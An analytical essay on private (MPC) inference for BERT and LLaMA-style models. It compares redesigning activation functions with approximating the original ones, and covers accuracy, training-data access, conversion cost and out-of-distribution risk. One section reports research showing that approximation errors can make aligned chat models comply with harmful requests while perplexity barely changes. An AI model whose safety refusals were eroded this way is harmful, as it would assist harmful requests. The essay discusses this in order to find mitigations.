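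Changing a function in a trained model without retraining can destroy its accuracy. PUMA tested this in BERT-base by replacing LayerNorm with BatchNorm, which uses averages fixed during training and so needs no square root for each input. The score on CoLA, the grammar task, fell from 0.616 to −0.020, which is no better than guessing. The unchanged model scored 0.613 when run under PUMA. PUMA reports choosing BatchNorm because MPCFormer's software uses it. If MPCFormer's timings also used BatchNorm, that would explain why the paper measured so little time outside softmax, GELU and the matrix products.

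With SHAFT, by contrast, an owner can load a model from the Hugging Face library and run it privately with a few lines of code. SHAFT translates the model into ONNX, a standard format for neural networks, and then into CrypTen operations. New functions still need their own approximations. LLaMA uses SiLU instead of GELU, so PUMA had to fit new polynomials, and Kei and Chow fitted 12 sine waves with a maximum error of 0.0054. But a protocol designer does this once for each function, whereas a redesign needs training for each model.

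The word "restricted" applies more to the software than to the idea of redesign. A system can support both ReLU attention and softmax, and the basic version of MPCViT still computes GELU. SHAFT itself accepts networks with other kinds of attention if the owner first trains them in PyTorch. An owner could therefore launch a service with an unchanged model and later switch to a redesigned one on the same software.

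### The claim of a 5% accuracy loss

With MPCFormer's Quad and 2Quad replacements, BERT-base's reported GLUE average falls from 82.8 to 80.3, a loss of 2.5 points, or 3%. Kei and Chow cite MPCFormer's GLUE results when they say that rough replacements such as these lose more than 5% in accuracy, and Cheng and colleagues repeat the figure. It fits some of the tasks but not the average.

Scores drop by 8.8 points on STS-B and 5.2 on CoLA, but GLUE measures these two tasks by correlation, not accuracy. The largest drop in accuracy is 4.8 points on RTE, or 6.9% of the original score. None of the other five tasks drops by more than 1.6 points.

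The 5% figure doesn't describe the network before distillation either, when it loses 21.9 points on average. Cheng and colleagues also attribute similar losses to SecFormer, but its distilled BERT-base loses only 0.9 points on average. For BERT-large with Quad and 2Quad, 5% is far too low, since that model lost 26 points in SecFormer's tests. The loss depends so much on the task, the model and the functions that no single percentage is useful.

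### Who has the training data?

Providers often fine-tune their models anyway. Kei and Chow tested SHAFT's accuracy on versions of BERT-base already fine-tuned for three passes on each task, and write that such fine-tuning "is often necessary". Li and colleagues treat fine-tuning as the normal case. *CryptPEFT*, Marill and SPRINT build the constraint into the fine-tuning itself, so the provider needs no data beyond what it already uses.

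However, the company that runs a model may not have the training data. It may have downloaded a classifier that someone else fine-tuned, or have had to delete the data. MPCFormer's distillation needs no labels and worked on RTE with about 125 sentence pairs, so such a company might be able to write or collect enough examples. But those pairs came from the original training set, so it is unclear how well substitutes would work.

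If the examples must stay encrypted, training has to run under MPC. Xie and colleagues measured a training step for a private adapter on a public model, using the standard approximations of general-purpose MPC software. Matrix products accounted for 9% of the communication, and softmax, GELU and LayerNorm accounted for nearly all the rest. Training also needs the derivative of every nonlinear function, and Adam, the usual optimiser, adds an inverse square root for every trained weight.

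Accuracy is also a problem, because fine-tuning produces values outside the range where the standard approximations work. While a bad approximation during inference spoils only one answer, an error during training enters the optimiser's running averages and distorts every later update.

Simple functions may be an advantage in private training. The servers can compute the slope of Quad from their shares without exchanging messages, while the slope of GELU is about as complicated as GELU itself. The objection could therefore favour redesign in this case, if the model can still learn the task with the simpler functions.

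### When does conversion pay for itself?

For BERT-base, computing power is a minor obstacle. Under MPCFormer's training schedule, the student processes about 11.2 million examples across the eight GLUE tasks, compared with 2.9 million for three passes of ordinary fine-tuning. Each example also takes about a third more computation because the teacher processes it too. Converting the model therefore takes roughly five times as much computation as the fine-tuning before it.

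The owner distils the model once and saves time on every query. For the film reviews in IMDb, MPCFormer used 30 passes over 25,000 training examples to distil the layers, and presumably 5 to distil the predictions. At 512 tokens per review, this training would take about nine hours on a GPU that performs ten trillion operations per second. The redesigned model then saves about 48 seconds per review on each of two GPUs, so it makes up for the training time after about 340 reviews. If a better protocol for the unchanged model reduced the saving to 5 seconds on each GPU, this would take about 3,200 reviews, which is still few for a busy service.

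These estimates leave out staff time and testing, which may well cost more than the GPU. Large decoders also need far more training. The *AERO* models, which had no GELU or LayerNorm, still lagged behind the originals after 4.8 billion training tokens, so conversion is less certain to succeed at all for such models.

### Counting conversions

Suppose a provider offers five tasks, updates its base model twice, and supports two protocols, one based on secret sharing and one on homomorphic encryption. With three versions of the base model and five tasks, the provider needs 15 fine-tuned models whichever approach it takes.

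| Approach | Fine-tuning runs | Conversions | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protocol-first | 15 | 0 | 15 |
| One redesign for both protocols | 15 | 15 | 30 |
| A separate redesign for each protocol | 15 | 30 | 45 |
| Adapters trained with their final functions, as in SPRINT | 15 | 0 | 15 |

A single redesign is enough if its functions run efficiently under both protocols. Squaring does, but ReLU is much slower under homomorphic encryption. Tailoring the functions to each task to improve accuracy creates more variants. *AutoPoly-HE* (2026), a system for homomorphic encryption, automatically selects polynomial activation functions for each dataset and model. This saves labour but doesn't reduce the number of models to convert and maintain.

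A provider that handles all five tasks by prompting one general model would need only three or six conversions. But each conversion would have to preserve everything the model can do, and nobody has shown this for a large decoder.

The zero for protocol-first systems is also too low in some cases. SOAL needs a few minutes of calibration for each model. Cheng and colleagues list BOLT and Ditto, two systems that approximate the original functions closely, as needing fine-tuning. PUMA attributes this to the shorter numbers both systems use to save time. Das and colleagues class only 7 of the 62 systems they reviewed as exact, while 40 approximate the original model and 14 modify it. Since the approximations differ between protocols, a careful provider would test all 15 models under both protocols, with or without a redesign.

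An owner who has trained a model for one protocol can still switch to another. The redesigned model computes the same functions under any protocol that supports them, although it may lose much of its speed advantage. The owner can also return to the original model, which served as the teacher, if a faster protocol appears.

### What fine-tuning can do to unfamiliar inputs

PUMA's developers also argue that retraining might not give satisfactory results, citing *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2022). That study compared two ways of adapting a pretrained image network, full fine-tuning, which changes all the weights, and linear probing, which trains only the last layer. Averaged over ten datasets, fine-tuning was more accurate than linear probing on familiar kinds of images (85% versus 83%) but less accurate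 on unfamiliar kinds (59% versus 66%).

A small example in the spirit of the study's theory shows how this can happen. Suppose the correct output is 2a + 2b, pretraining has produced the useful feature a + b, and b is 0 in every training example. Linear probing keeps the feature and learns to multiply it by 2, which is correct for every input. Fine-tuning adjusts the feature and the multiplier at the same time. If the multiplier starts at zero, training ends with a multiplier of about 1.25 and a feature of about 1.6a + b. The feature's weight on b stays at 1 because b is always 0 in training. The output is then about 2a + 1.25b, which is correct on the training data but too low whenever b is positive.

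Kumar and colleagues' simple remedy is to train the head first and then fine-tune the whole network. The head then needs little further change, so the features stay closer to their original values. The method was one percentage point more accurate than ordinary fine-tuning on familiar images and ten points more accurate on unfamiliar ones.

The study only weakly supports the objection. It compares fine-tuning with linear probing, while the choice here is between a fine-tuned model and a redesigned version of it. The BERT models that PUMA runs on GLUE tasks were also fine-tuned, so they may already have the same distortion. MPCFormer's student also starts with the teacher's trained head, rather than the randomly initialized head that causes the distortion in the study.

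The theory does suggest a different risk, though, which is that a redesigned network may work poorly on text unlike its training examples. In ordinary fine-tuning, whatever the training examples don't affect keeps its good pretrained value. In a redesigned network, the new functions have already disturbed those values. If the swap had turned the feature a + b into 0.7a + 0.4b, training on examples with b = 0 could repair only the coefficient of a. Different inputs share many of the same weights in real networks, so the damage might be smaller. But 125 sentence pairs can be enough for a test set of similar sentences and still leave much of the network poorly adjusted for other text. Distilling on varied general text, as *TinyBERT* did, should reduce this risk.

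### Values outside the expected range

Polynomials such as Quad pose another risk because they differ greatly from the functions they replace when values are large. A network can learn to keep its values small on the training data, but an unusual input may still produce a large value.

*Efficient and High-Accuracy Private CNN Inference with Helper-Assisted Malicious Security* (2025) describes this approach for image networks. During training, a penalty discourages values outside the polynomial's range, and clipping forces any that remain back into it. The final network runs without clipping, presumably because clipping would need comparisons. Without it, an unfamiliar image could push a value out of range.

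Accurate GELU protocols use comparisons to handle such values, so a redesign saves time partly by removing a safeguard. Protocol-first systems can also fail on unusual inputs. For example, SHAFT can clip two large attention scores to the same value, and SOAL can miss a maximum that lies outside the positions it checks.

There is little evidence on how often any of this matters. Li and colleagues found that automated text attacks worked about as well on the redesigned BERT-base as on the original. Those attacks make small changes to ordinary examples, so they reveal little about how the model handles different kinds of text. Nobody seems to have published tests of how Transformers redesigned for MPC perform on out-of-distribution data, or of how well their confidence matches their accuracy (calibration).

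### Does the model still refuse harmful requests?

Approximate functions may also weaken the training that teaches chat models to refuse harmful requests. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Activation Approximations Can Incur Safety Vulnerabilities Even in Aligned LLMs*. They estimated the errors that four private-inference systems would cause in Llama-3.1-8B and added random noise of the same size to the model, without retraining it. The original model complied with about one in 520 harmful requests, but with the noise it complied with between a fifth and more than half.

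Iron, BOLT, BumbleBee and NEXUS all approximate the functions of an existing model, so keeping the original weights doesn't guarantee the original behaviour. But the random noise may overstate the problem. It raised perplexity from 8.05 to at least 11.28, a large loss of general quality. PUMA uses the same type of GELU approximation as BumbleBee, and it changed LLaMA-7B's perplexity by less than 0.1 in an actual run. Unlike random noise, real approximations also make the same error every time they receive the same value.

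A more worrying result comes from a method for ordinary hardware that sets small activations to zero. Removing a quarter of the activations barely changed perplexity, which was 8.09, but the model complied with 29% of the harmful requests. A model can therefore become seriously less safe with little change in perplexity, which is one of the main measures of quality for PUMA, SOAL and *AERO* on decoders.

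Errors in the first few layers did the most damage. Harmful prompts normally produce similar internal states in these layers, and the errors moved those states closer to the ones harmless prompts produce. Marill's frozen lower layers would avoid this problem because the client runs them without approximation.

Zhang and colleagues point out that a provider who retrains a chat model with new functions, as MPCFormer does with BERT, would also need safety examples and the computing power to train on them. A hospital that runs a consultation service is unlikely to have either. The researchers propose that the original developer add simulated errors during safety training, so that the released model tolerates many kinds of approximation. In their tests, this made models more resistant to the errors. Building a constraint into training can thus give later users more freedom to choose a protocol.

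### When the objection is decisive

The objection is decisive for a company that hosts other people's models, because its customers may upload any checkpoint, often without training data, and expect it to work the same day. It is also decisive for a model owner who has no text resembling the task, or whose models change so often that each one handles only a few hundred queries. The effects of a drastic redesign on a general chat model's refusals and rare abilities are untested, which is reason enough to avoid one for now.

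The objection about flexibility is weak for a provider that runs one stable classifier, still has the training data and answers thousands of queries over a slow network. Such a provider has probably fine-tuned the model already and can test the converted version on its own inputs. A mild redesign that keeps GELU and replaces only softmax adds one training run and usually lowers accuracy by about a point. The provider can also keep using the original model for inputs the new one does badly on.
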